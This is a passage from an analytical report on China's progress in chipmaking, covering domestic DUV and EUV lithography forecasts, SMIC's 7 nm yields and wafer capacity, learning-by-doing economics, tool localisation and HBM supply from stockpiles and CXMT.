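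Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, sees such announcements partly as an argument for lifting export controls, since they suggest China will get the technology anyway. He told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China had also publicised a 193 nm machine a few years earlier, but that no news of its use in mass production had followed. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese media claims that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV in 2025 and mass production in 2026 also went unconfirmed.

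### The first immersion machines

The DUV effort is further along. In late July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. A day later Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a company with two state-owned shareholders and no website. Aishengna has absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the first are due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. By comparison, ASML sells roughly 130 immersion machines a year. Some outlets have wrongly called the Chinese machines EUV.

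In September the Financial Times gave a higher figure, 12 machines by the end of 2026, and attributed them to Yuliangsheng. These may well be the same machines, since Aishengna has taken in Yuliangsheng's staff and the two share an address, so adding the figures together could count machines twice. Local suppliers have already delayed production this year, and some critical parts still come from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026).

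Five machines hardly amount to mass production, but 25 would matter if they worked as well as ASML's. A machine that processed 140 wafers an hour and ran three-quarters of the time could make about 920,000 wafer exposures a year. If a 7 nm wafer needs 50 immersion exposures, a plausible assumption, 25 such machines would be enough for nearly 40,000 wafers a month. At half the speed and half the running time, they could manage fewer than 10,000, and spoiled wafers would reduce that further. Potkin's source said that the machine needs more testing and is still far from matching ASML's. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan cautioned that building a few machines is very different from building ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

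### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In June 2026, a month before this news, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published estimates of when Chinese immersion machines will be in large-scale commercial use for making 7 nm chips, and when Chinese EUV machines will be for 5 nm chips. Both estimates assume that China will need as long as ASML and its customers did.

The group does this in two ways. Its industry method measures how long the whole technology took to go from the first serious work to commercial chips, and adds that time to the date China began. Its product method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML took from there.

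| Machine and method | Interval | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, industry | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 2002, SMEE's founding | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, industry | 27 years, from ASML's first 248 nm machine (1991) to 2018 | 2011, SMEE's first 248 nm machine | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, product | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to one capable of 7 nm (2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
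| Immersion DUV, product | 11 years, from 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2036 |
| EUV, industry | 23 years, from the EUV LLC consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 2015, the "Made in China 2025" plan | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | 23 years, as above | 2021, Huawei's and SiCarrier's entry | 2044 |
| EUV, product | 12 years, from ASML's demonstration machine of 2008 to 2020 | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
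| EUV, product | 14 years, from ASML's demonstration machine of 2006 to 2020 | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |

The overall ranges are 2032 to 2038 for DUV and 2037 to 2044 for EUV. The AI Futures Project treats them as a starting point, to be adjusted for differences between China's position and ASML's. The ranges are based on the history of essentially one company, and several of the dates are debatable. CSET, for example, describes EUV as a 30-year race that ended in 2019, which would make the interval considerably longer than 23 years.

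The latest EUV date, 2044, looks too late. It assumes that China began in earnest in 2021 and moves at ASML's pace. ASML and its partners took 9 to 11 years from 1997 to reach their demonstration machines, so on these assumptions China would have had a prototype between 2030 and 2032, but it had one in 2025. If China did begin in 2021, it covered this stage more than twice as fast as ASML, and at that speed it would reach commercial 5 nm chips around 2029 to 2031. If it began in 2015, it took ten years, about as long as ASML, and the product method's 2037 to 2039 looks reasonable. Moving the starting date from 2015 to 2021 therefore delays the forecast by six years at ASML's pace, but it also implies that China is faster than ASML.

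The faster pace is not a sound basis for forecasts into the 2030s, because the team built the prototype with ASML parts and former ASML staff.

### Whether the July news refutes the forecast

Aishengna has begun to build machines of the 28 nm class, meaning that they can print the patterns of a 28 nm chip in single exposures. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the start of production as an embarrassment for a forecast "barely a month old", but that forecast is about when fabs will use Chinese machines to make 7 nm chips commercially and in large numbers. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, reports the production news alongside the forecast's latest date, 2038, without treating the news as disproof of the forecast.

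According to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*, a 28 nm machine can in principle help make a 7 nm chip through multipatterning, and SMIC is reportedly trying this. But Tom's Hardware expects that going below 10 nm will take redesigned machines and several more years. If SMIC soon shows a 7 nm chip made with a Chinese machine, that won't disprove the forecast unless SMIC can also sell such chips in volume.

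The news justifies a small adjustment to the forecast. The AI Futures Project already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and it compared the expected machine with one that ASML launched in 2009. If the expected machine has arrived in 2026, China is a year ahead of this schedule, and the product method's range moves from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035.

A different comparison gives a later date. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 14 years before TSMC sold 7 nm chips, and the same gap counted from 2026 would end in 2040. That date is probably too pessimistic, since ASML's 2004 machine had much weaker optics than a 28 nm machine needs.

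### Other forecasts and what they measure

The Swiss bank UBS studied Chinese patents on light sources and lasers and concluded in September 2026 that China was about where ASML stood in 2004. It expects high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years and no viable EUV machine within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The immersion estimate, 2028 to 2031, is not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's later one, because it concerns the number of machines and the reports of it do not mention 7 nm chips. UBS's EUV forecast, which means after 2036, agrees with the AI Futures Project's. Patents are an uncertain guide, since they record inventions and provide little evidence of whether a machine runs reliably.

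The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* infers that Dutch licences for immersion machines will stop mattering long before China catches up in EUV. That order seems right, but the licences will still matter as long as Chinese fabs get more chips from an ASML machine than from a Chinese one.

Forecasts from industry executives and analysts vary widely. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have wholly domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project points out that ASML's own EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel's prediction could come true more than a decade before China makes EUV chips for sale. Didier Scemama of Bank of America told Nikkei Asia that progress might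 take five, 10 or 15 years, and that the resulting machines were unlikely to compete with ASML's but would be "good enough for China".

RAND, an American research institute, tried to avoid such vagueness by specifying a speed. In late 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a website where volunteers estimate probabilities, asked two questions:

- Will a Chinese organisation produce immersion DUV machines capable of at least 140 wafers an hour before 1 January 2026?
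- Will a Chinese organisation produce or sell EUV machines capable of at least 90 wafers an hour before 1 January 2030?

In early November 2024, forecasters collectively gave the first a 25% chance, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. Chinese companies were still testing prototypes at the deadline, so the sceptics appear to have been right. Forecasters had done better on an easier question in 2022, when they gave a 3% chance that SMEE would list a more advanced machine on its website. SMEE did not list one.

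RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* then compared the crowd with a panel of experts in a workshop. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the experts were slightly more accurate, and both groups named similar factors. Since only the first question has passed its deadline, this is weak evidence that experts are better at such forecasts. The definition also has a gap, because a machine that processes 140 wafers an hour could still align them too badly to make 7 nm chips.

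Much of the disagreement disappears when each prediction stands next to the date on which ASML or its customers reached the same point.

| Milestone | ASML and its customers | China | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First immersion machines delivered | 2004 | 2026, as planned | 22 |
| Commercial 7 nm chips with immersion machines | 2018 | 2032–2038 (AI Futures Project) | 14–20 |
| First working EUV prototype | 2001 | 2025 (Reuters) | 24 |
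| First test chips with EUV | 2008 | 2028 (official target) or 2030 (people close to the project) | 20–22 |
| Commercial 5 nm chips with EUV | 2020 | 2037–2044 (AI Futures Project) | 17–24 |

A forecast of a Chinese EUV chip in 2030 and a forecast of Chinese EUV production around 2040 may reflect the same view of China's progress. ASML's customers took 12 years to get from the first test chips to commercial 5 nm chips. If China makes its first chips in 2030 and takes equally long, it will reach that stage in 2042. The dispute is over whether China can shorten those 12 years.

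### What could make China faster or slower than ASML

China knows that EUV works and roughly how, which saves it some research. For example, it can skip xenon, which ASML's developers tried as the material for their light source before they settled on tin. But most of ASML's last decade before production went into power, reliability and adapting the rest of the fab. Cymer had already chosen tin when it began its long struggle to raise the light source's power to 250 W.

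Nikon and Canon gave up on EUV when they could not see a profit, but state funding means China's developers do not need one soon. The third phase of the national chip fund has 344 billion yuan ($48 billion), with lithography among its priorities. Demand could also be much larger than it was for ASML's early machines. Chipmakers bought a few dozen of those a year, mainly to make phone chips, while the AI Futures Project thinks China might want more than 100 a year for AI chips. Suppliers of mirrors or lasers can invest with more confidence if they expect orders on that scale.

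China's suppliers are the strongest reason to expect delay. ASML could turn to Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, which already led their fields, whereas many of China's suppliers grew out of university laboratories. James puts China's share of the immersion photoresist market below 1%, so even a machine made entirely in China would stop if Japan withheld the resist. China can fund several attempts at each component, but it can't complete the machine until every component is ready.

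Fabs matter as much as suppliers in developing lithography machines, because they find the machines' faults. SMIC, which had about $8 billion in revenue in 2024 compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025, has less experience telling whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer. Export controls on etching, deposition and inspection equipment make this harder. Chinese fabs also have a large stock of foreign machines they can use instead. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly bought enough from ASML to keep expanding for several years.

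Chinese chipmakers are becoming less reluctant to use domestic tools. Nikkei Asia found that SMIC and CXMT have accepted significantly lower yields to use them. An engineer at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, said that fabs share data from their foreign machines to help local companies tune their own. YMTC bought about half its equipment from American companies before the United States restricted it in 2022, and it is now moving to plants with mostly Chinese tools. Lithography could follow the same course. The Chinese academics and executives who called for a national effort in a journal article proposed a wholly domestic 7 nm line in trial operation as a goal for the five-year plan that runs to 2030, which would put large-scale output in the early 2030s.

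The earlier half of the DUV range is more likely, because the machines have reached fabs that need them. The late 2030s remain the most likely time for EUV, with a real chance of a few years earlier if the light source and mirrors improve together. The MATCH Act could speed up the DUV effort. It would bar ASML from servicing the machines China already has, which would cut the output of advanced chips in the short term but give Chinese lithography companies the committed customers that SMEE never had.

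## Fabrication plants: yield, experience and capacity

A fab can have every machine it needs and still produce few working chips. A modern chip goes through about a thousand steps, and a fault at almost any of them can ruin it. If each of 1,000 steps left 99.9% of the chips intact, only 37% would work at the end. If each step left 99.99% intact, 90% would work. Engineers therefore spend years looking for errors that are barely noticeable at any single step.

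### Why large chips fail more often

Engineers usually count faults by area. Suppose that fatal defects, such as dust specks and broken wires, land at random on the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A chip of area A then has A × D defects on average, and the share of chips with none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

The table applies this formula to dies. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and a large AI chip may combine several.

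| Die | Area | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 1.2 cm² | 70% | 89% |
| One of two dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 | 4 cm² | 30% | 67% |
| One of two dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C | 6.65 cm² | 14% | 51% |
| Large AI chip | 8 cm² | 9% | 45% |

A fab with 0.3 defects per square centimeter could make phone chips profitably while throwing away ten of every eleven large AI chips. Cutting defects to 0.1 per square centimeter would give it about a quarter more working phone chips but five times as many working large AI chips.

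The formula underestimates the yield of AI chips for two reasons. Defects tend to cluster, so some chips have several while others have none. An AI chip also contains many copies of the same processing unit, and its maker can switch off faulty copies and still sell the chip. Nvidia's H100 has 144 such units and normally runs 132. If an 8 cm² chip could tolerate any two defects, its yield at 0.3 defects per cm² would rise from 9% to 57%. The real gain is smaller, because a defect in the circuits that all the units share still ruins the chip.

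Makers can also use smaller dies. The research group Epoch AI notes that Huawei shrank the two dies of its main AI chip from about 665 mm² each in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950, probably to improve yield. At 0.3 defects per cm², this would double the share of good dies. But splitting a chip helps only if the maker tests the dies before packaging them. Two untested 400 mm² dies would both work 9% of the time, no more often than one 800 mm² die. A maker that tests first and pairs only good dies can use 30% of all the dies it makes. However, moving data between dies takes time and power, and the packaging step can also fail.

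### SMIC's 7 nm processes

SMIC has developed three versions of its 7 nm process, N+1, N+2 and N+3, all using immersion DUV machines. It shipped its first N+1 chips around 2022. N+2 appeared in Huawei's 2023 phone chip, and N+3 appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, places N+3 well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

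SemiAnalysis, which has its own teardown laboratory, compared Huawei's Kirin 9030, made on SMIC's N+3 process, with a budget phone chip that TSMC made on N6, a refined 7 nm process that uses some EUV (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). By its measure, N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre and N6 about 108 million. To reach this density, SMIC places its finest wires 32.5 nm apart, which takes quadruple patterning, while TSMC's are about 40 nm apart and need only double patterning. Huawei's chip uses far more power than the best phone chips. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on 1 W than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 W, partly because Apple has a newer process and partly because its core design is better.

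N+3 is much less promising for AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts that SMIC makes production-quality phone chips with N+3, but expects low yields on data-centre chips because they are much larger, the process is new and DUV has limits. Both can be true under the yield formula. At 0.3 defects per cm², two-thirds of Kirin 9030 phone chips, which measure about 1.4 cm², would work, compared with 9% of 8 cm² chips. The objection is therefore weaker for small dies. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considered whether smaller dies, advanced packaging and a doubling of SMIC's wafer output could together make Chinese AI chips commercially viable.

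SMIC could still make its transistors denser without EUV. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that a future N+4 could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, and that an N+5 with its power wiring on the back of the wafer could go further. Each change is plausible by itself, but more layers would need quadruple patterning, and the errors add up. Intel's 10 nm process also relied on quadruple patterning and came about three years late, even though Intel could buy any machine it wanted.

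Huawei also plans to stack circuits. It says this method, LogicFolding, will give it 1.4 nm chips by 2031, three years after TSMC, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). Huawei bases the 1.4 nm figure on the total number of transistors in all the layers over a given area. STEEL Team and colleagues calculate that, by the same count, an AMD chip from 2026 already has over 50% more transistors per square millimetre than Huawei plans for 2031. One bad layer ruins the stack, so stacking also makes a low yield worse unless Huawei can test the layers before bonding them.

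Bloomberg and MERICS both put SMIC about five years behind TSMC. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* mocks the excitement about SMIC's N+3 process and argues that the gap has grown from four years in 2023 to six. The five- and six-year estimates are close, given that each depends on which TSMC process one treats as equivalent to SMIC's.

### How many of SMIC's AI chips work

Estimates of SMIC's yields conflict. DIGITIMES cites press reports from September 2024 that put yields at 20% for the Ascend 910C and 50% for the older 910B, and says Huawei has since doubled the 910C's yield and is aiming for 60%. The Japanese bank Mizuho put the 910C's yield at about 30% in May 2025, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that Morgan Stanley estimated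 the 910B's yield at 30% in 2025, rising to 70% by 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips.

Some of these figures may measure different things. The 910C consists of two 910B dies. If half the dies worked and Huawei paired them without testing them first, only a quarter of the pairs would work, close to the reported 20%. Many of the 910C's dies also came from TSMC, as Epoch AI points out, so their yield is not evidence of SMIC's.

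The formula gives a rough check on the forecast. A 30% yield on a 6.65 cm² die implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre, and 70% implies about 0.05. TSMC's 7 nm process had roughly 0.1 once mature. To reach 70%, SMIC would therefore need about half TSMC's defect density despite more difficult patterning, unless Morgan Stanley's figure counts partly faulty chips that Huawei can still sell.

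### How many wafers China can make

Estimates of capacity differ just as widely. In February 2026 China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month with its most advanced processes, according to Nikkei's sources in Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had forecast that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, then 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. UBS estimates 30,000 to 50,000, but this includes 28 nm and 22 nm chips, so the figure for 7 nm is considerably lower, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

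Part of the disagreement may arise because some estimates are based on installed machines and others on wafers processed. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key machines early and might be unable to use them in 2026 because it had not obtained the equipment that goes with them. An outsider who counted lithography machines would overestimate such a plant's output.

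The uncertainties in capacity and yield multiply, so the range of possible output is wide. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. China could make nearly 6 million good dies a year with 20,000 wafers a month and a 30% yield, or 40 million with 60,000 wafers a month and a 70% yield. Actual output is lower in either case, because SMIC also makes phone chips on these lines and Huawei is short of HBM.

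Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity to stop limiting Ascend production by the end of 2025. In July 2026, however, 15 Chinese AI chip companies were competing for this capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Both views could be right if Huawei gets its wafers first and the others share what remains.

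China aims for 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030, according to Nikkei. The second target looks out of reach. SMIC's capacity for all kinds of chips was 1.097 million 20 cm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to AnySilicon. That equals about 490,000 of the 30 cm wafers that advanced fabs use. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. If they ran three-quarters of the time and each wafer needed 50 exposures, as assumed earlier for Chinese machines, making another 500,000 wafers a month would take about 140 of them, roughly as many as ASML sells worldwide in a year. It would take more than 300 Chinese machines at the assumed 140 wafers an hour, and Aishengna plans to make 20 in 2027.

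Other Chinese producers will soon join SMIC. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, can reportedly make 7 nm chips and plans to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders, and conclude that sanctions on SMIC alone will lose much of their effect. Huawei is also building fabs through affiliated companies. In 2025 Patel and colleagues cited reports that these fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026, but they were still setting up pilot lines in February 2026.

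### Learning by doing

A fab lowers its defect count mainly through practice. Engineers find faults on wafers, trace them to a machine or a setting, adjust it and check the next batch. Economists call the resulting fall in costs learning by doing. They measure it with the learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a chip falls each time the total number made doubles. At a rate of 20%, costs fall to 80% of their starting level after one doubling, 64% after two and 51% after three.

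Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied 32 makers of DRAM, the standard kind of memory chip, over seven generations between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. The learning rate averaged 20%. The learning came mainly from better yield, since up to 90% of a new type of chip could be faulty at first and under 10% later. A company learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another company, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Most companies had made less than a quarter of all the chips in a generation, so in total they learned more from their rivals' production than from their own.

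Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, found a similar rate, 22%, for contract chipmakers. They used 17,089 survey responses from the chipmakers' customers between 2004 and 2019. Apart from a small constant, their model measures a producer's experience with a process as

experience = own output + 0.18 × own output of other processes + 0.14 × foreign output of the same process

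and costs fall in proportion to experience raised to the power 0.36. A wafer made at home therefore teaches about seven times as much as a wafer made abroad.

A hypothetical example shows how much a chipmaker can gain from foreign experience. Suppose a leader has made 10 million wafers with a process, a follower in another country has made 1 million, and neither has made anything else. If the follower can learn from the leader, its experience counts as 2.4 million wafers and its costs are 1.7 times the leader's. If it is cut off, its costs are 2.3 times the leader's. It could make up for the lost learning by producing another 1.4 million wafers, which would take 28 months at 50,000 a month.

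Goldberg and colleagues infer learning across borders indirectly, from late entrants such as China, whose prices started lower than Taiwan's and Japan's had. They cannot rule out temporary subsidies as the cause, though the pattern appears in every follower country they examined. The estimated learning rate depends heavily on the assumption that producers learn across borders. Without it, the rate falls to 12%, and if producers also learn nothing from their other processes, it falls to 4.5%.

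China may now learn less from abroad than these figures suggest. Goldberg and colleagues think chipmakers learn from one another through shared customers and machine suppliers. For example, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught parts of the production process to CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, according to Patel and colleagues. Export controls restrict such contacts for advanced chips. SMIC's leading rivals have also moved to EUV, so few of them are still learning to make wires this fine with quadruple patterning. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

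Economists disagree about how much experience carries over to the next process. Irwin and Klenow found significant carryover in only two of the seven generations of DRAM they studied. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that experience generally carried over between generations of EPROMs, another type of memory chip. If Gruber's result holds for processors, the years SMIC spent on N+2 also helped it with N+3.

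Chipmakers learn little from production volume alone. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work to improve yields, and finds that a company loses some of its knowledge when it moves a new process to another plant. Hua Hong can therefore expect lower yields than SMIC at first, even if it has SMIC's complete instructions.

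### Chinese machines for the other steps

Chinese toolmakers have advanced much faster in etching, deposition and cleaning than in lithography. Domestic machines made up 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. The share was over 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for inspection and measurement, and 18% for lithography. Multipatterning probably helped makers of etching and deposition machines by raising demand for their products.

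Naura, which makes etching and deposition machines, became the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company by sales in 2025, ahead of the American inspection specialist KLA. Its revenue was 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of that year, compared with 6 billion in all of 2020. AMEC, best known for etching, increased its revenue by more than 30% in 2025, and ACM Research, which specializes in cleaning equipment, brought in $901 million. Since the end of 2025, fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese companies. The rule guarantees sales to toolmakers whose machines are not yet as good as foreign ones, and it gives them the practice on real wafers that SMEE lacked for so long.

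These shares cover all Chinese fabs, most of which make older chips. SMIC developed N+3 using equipment it had bought before 2022 and some domestic tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. The chip executives who called for a national lithography effort in 2026, including the head of Naura, also described China's whole tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

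The memory maker YMTC has gone furthest towards fabs with mostly Chinese machines, but it has an easier task than SMIC. YMTC makes flash memory, which gains capacity by stacking more layers and so depends more on etching and deposition than on fine lithography. A 7 nm processor needs fine lithography as well. It also needs good inspection tools so that engineers can find and correct defects, and three-quarters of Chinese purchases of these tools still go to foreign suppliers. A fab that switched entirely to Chinese machines would have to repeat much of its learning, because each new machine has its own faults.

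### What time, money and volume can buy

A government can afford low yields. Assuming a 30% yield, Morgan Stanley estimated that in 2025 a 910B would cost Huawei 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) and a 910C 110,000 yuan (about $15,000), Wccftech reports. Both costs are less than Nvidia has typically charged for an H100. SMIC's finances are also healthy. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But the AI-related chips that Zhao credited for the record were mostly supporting parts, such as controllers and specialty memory.

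Money is less useful for increasing output. A fab with a 30% yield has to process 2.3 times as many wafers as one with a 70% yield to make the same number of working chips, so it needs about 2.3 times as many machines. SMIC can't simply order more of the machines it lacks. Higher yields are therefore especially valuable to China, because they let it make more chips with the machines it already has.

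Larger volumes speed up learning, but each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as many wafers as the one before. Larger volumes also don't shorten the two or three months an advanced wafer spends in the fab, so engineers see the full effect of a change only a few times a year.

A follower can still catch up on any one process given enough years, because yields cannot rise above 100% and the leader's eventually stop improving. China has done this before. In the survey data of Goldberg and colleagues, customers reported yields above 75% for all their Chinese orders between 2005 and 2008 and for 89% of their Taiwanese ones. The Taiwanese share was probably lower because Taiwan was making newer and more difficult chips. SMIC's poor yields at 7 nm are therefore likely to be a problem for years, not decades. Inexperience can keep China behind for longer only if the leaders keep introducing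 processes that China has not yet had the machines to practise.

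## Memory, materials, software and spare parts

A fab with good machines and experienced engineers still depends on regular deliveries. It buys a lithography machine once and can run it for decades, but it constantly uses up photoresist, gases and spare parts. A fab can't expand if suppliers refuse to sell it machines, but it has to stop production altogether if they withhold photoresist and its stock runs out.

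### How long a stockpile lasts

A buyer that expects a cut can stock up beforehand. The stock then lasts for

years of cover = stock / yearly use

unless the goods spoil first. The table uses invented figures for a group of fabs.

| Item | Stock | Yearly use | Stock / use | Shelf life | Stock lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 30,000 litres | 10,000 litres | 3 years | 9 months | 9 months |
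| Spare laser parts | 60 | 30 | 2 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| Blank masks | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4 years | 10 years | 4 years |

The group has three years' worth of photoresist, but it becomes unusable after nine months because resist is a mixture of reactive chemicals that slowly changes in the bottle. Real resists typically keep for six months to a year. Running out of blank masks does less harm, since the fabs can keep making existing chips with the masks they have.

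Growth shortens these periods. A fab that doubles its consumption every year uses up a three-year supply in two years. If domestic suppliers can meet half the demand, a stock that doesn't spoil lasts twice as long.

### How HBM works and why AI chips need it

HBM is a stack of DRAM dies. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes through each die and fills them with copper to make vertical wires, called through-silicon vias. It grinds the dies thin, stacks eight or more on a base die and bonds each to the next, usually with heat, pressure and tiny bumps of solder. A packaging plant then places the stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with fine wiring.

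The short distance leaves room for many wires. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has 1,024 data connections. Each carries 9.2 gigabits a second, for a total of nearly 1.2 terabytes a second.

AI chips need fast memory most when they generate text, because they have to read the model from memory for every token (a word or part of a word). Huawei sells two versions of its Ascend 950 with the same processor. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second from HBM, while the 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second from slower memory that is probably not HBM, according to Epoch AI. If each token requires reading 100 gigabytes, the 950DT can produce about 40 tokens a second for one user and the 950PR about 16. Each chip can serve many users with one read of the model, but slow memory still delays every answer.

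Slow memory matters less when a chip processes a long prompt, because the chip handles many tokens at once and does more arithmetic on each byte it reads. Huawei designed the 950PR for that stage and reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Much of model training also processes many tokens at once. But in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model generates large numbers of answers and learns from their scores. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for reinforcement learning with leading language models.

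### The 2024 controls and the Chinese stockpile

SK Hynix had 50% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024, after months of press predictions, and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues count 13 million HBM stacks that China obtained from abroad. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million between the announcement and the deadline.

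Patel and colleagues calculate that the stockpile of 13 million foreign memory stacks is enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, or about eight stacks each. By their figures, Huawei was due to ship about 650,000 910Cs and 150,000 older Ascends in 2025. If the older chips take four stacks each, those shipments would use just under 6 million stacks a year, and the stockpile would last a little over two years. But Patel and colleagues also thought that China could make enough processors for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, which would use up 13 million stacks in less than four months. They expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI puts the date in 2026.

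China's requests suggest that memory became the main obstacle. In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. The shortage has since worsened. Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM for its next flagship chip, according to a report in The Information summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). A broker in Shenzhen said one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, eight units would cost $32,000, more than the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a complete 950DT.

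### CXMT's progress

CXMT is the most likely domestic supplier. Its phone memory already matches the published speeds of the leading South Korean and American products, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). HBM is harder to make. Reuters' sources said in October 2026 that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers, but that only 20% to 30% of its output worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, in tests.

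HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) breaks the yield into two parts. About 30% of the memory dies work and about 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for a combined 21%. If that is right, CXMT is already fairly good at stacking, because each bond has to succeed about 96% of the time for 70% of eight-layer stacks to survive. The dies are the larger problem, and CXMT can improve them through the same practice that raises yields in any fab.

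CXMT could make up for low yields with volume. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026. If each wafer has room for 500 memory dies, a plausible number, then 150 work and CXMT gets 13 good stacks from them. At that rate, CXMT would produce about 4.7 million stacks a year, compared with over 15 million at SK Hynix's yield.

CXMT's equipment is also less exposed to the controls than SMIC's. Patel and colleagues report that it stockpiled several years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy machines from Japan to make through-silicon vias. The newest bonding machines are restricted, but older ones can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET are also developing the stacking steps, so controls on CXMT alone would not cover all of that work.

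### Whether any Chinese company ships HBM in volume

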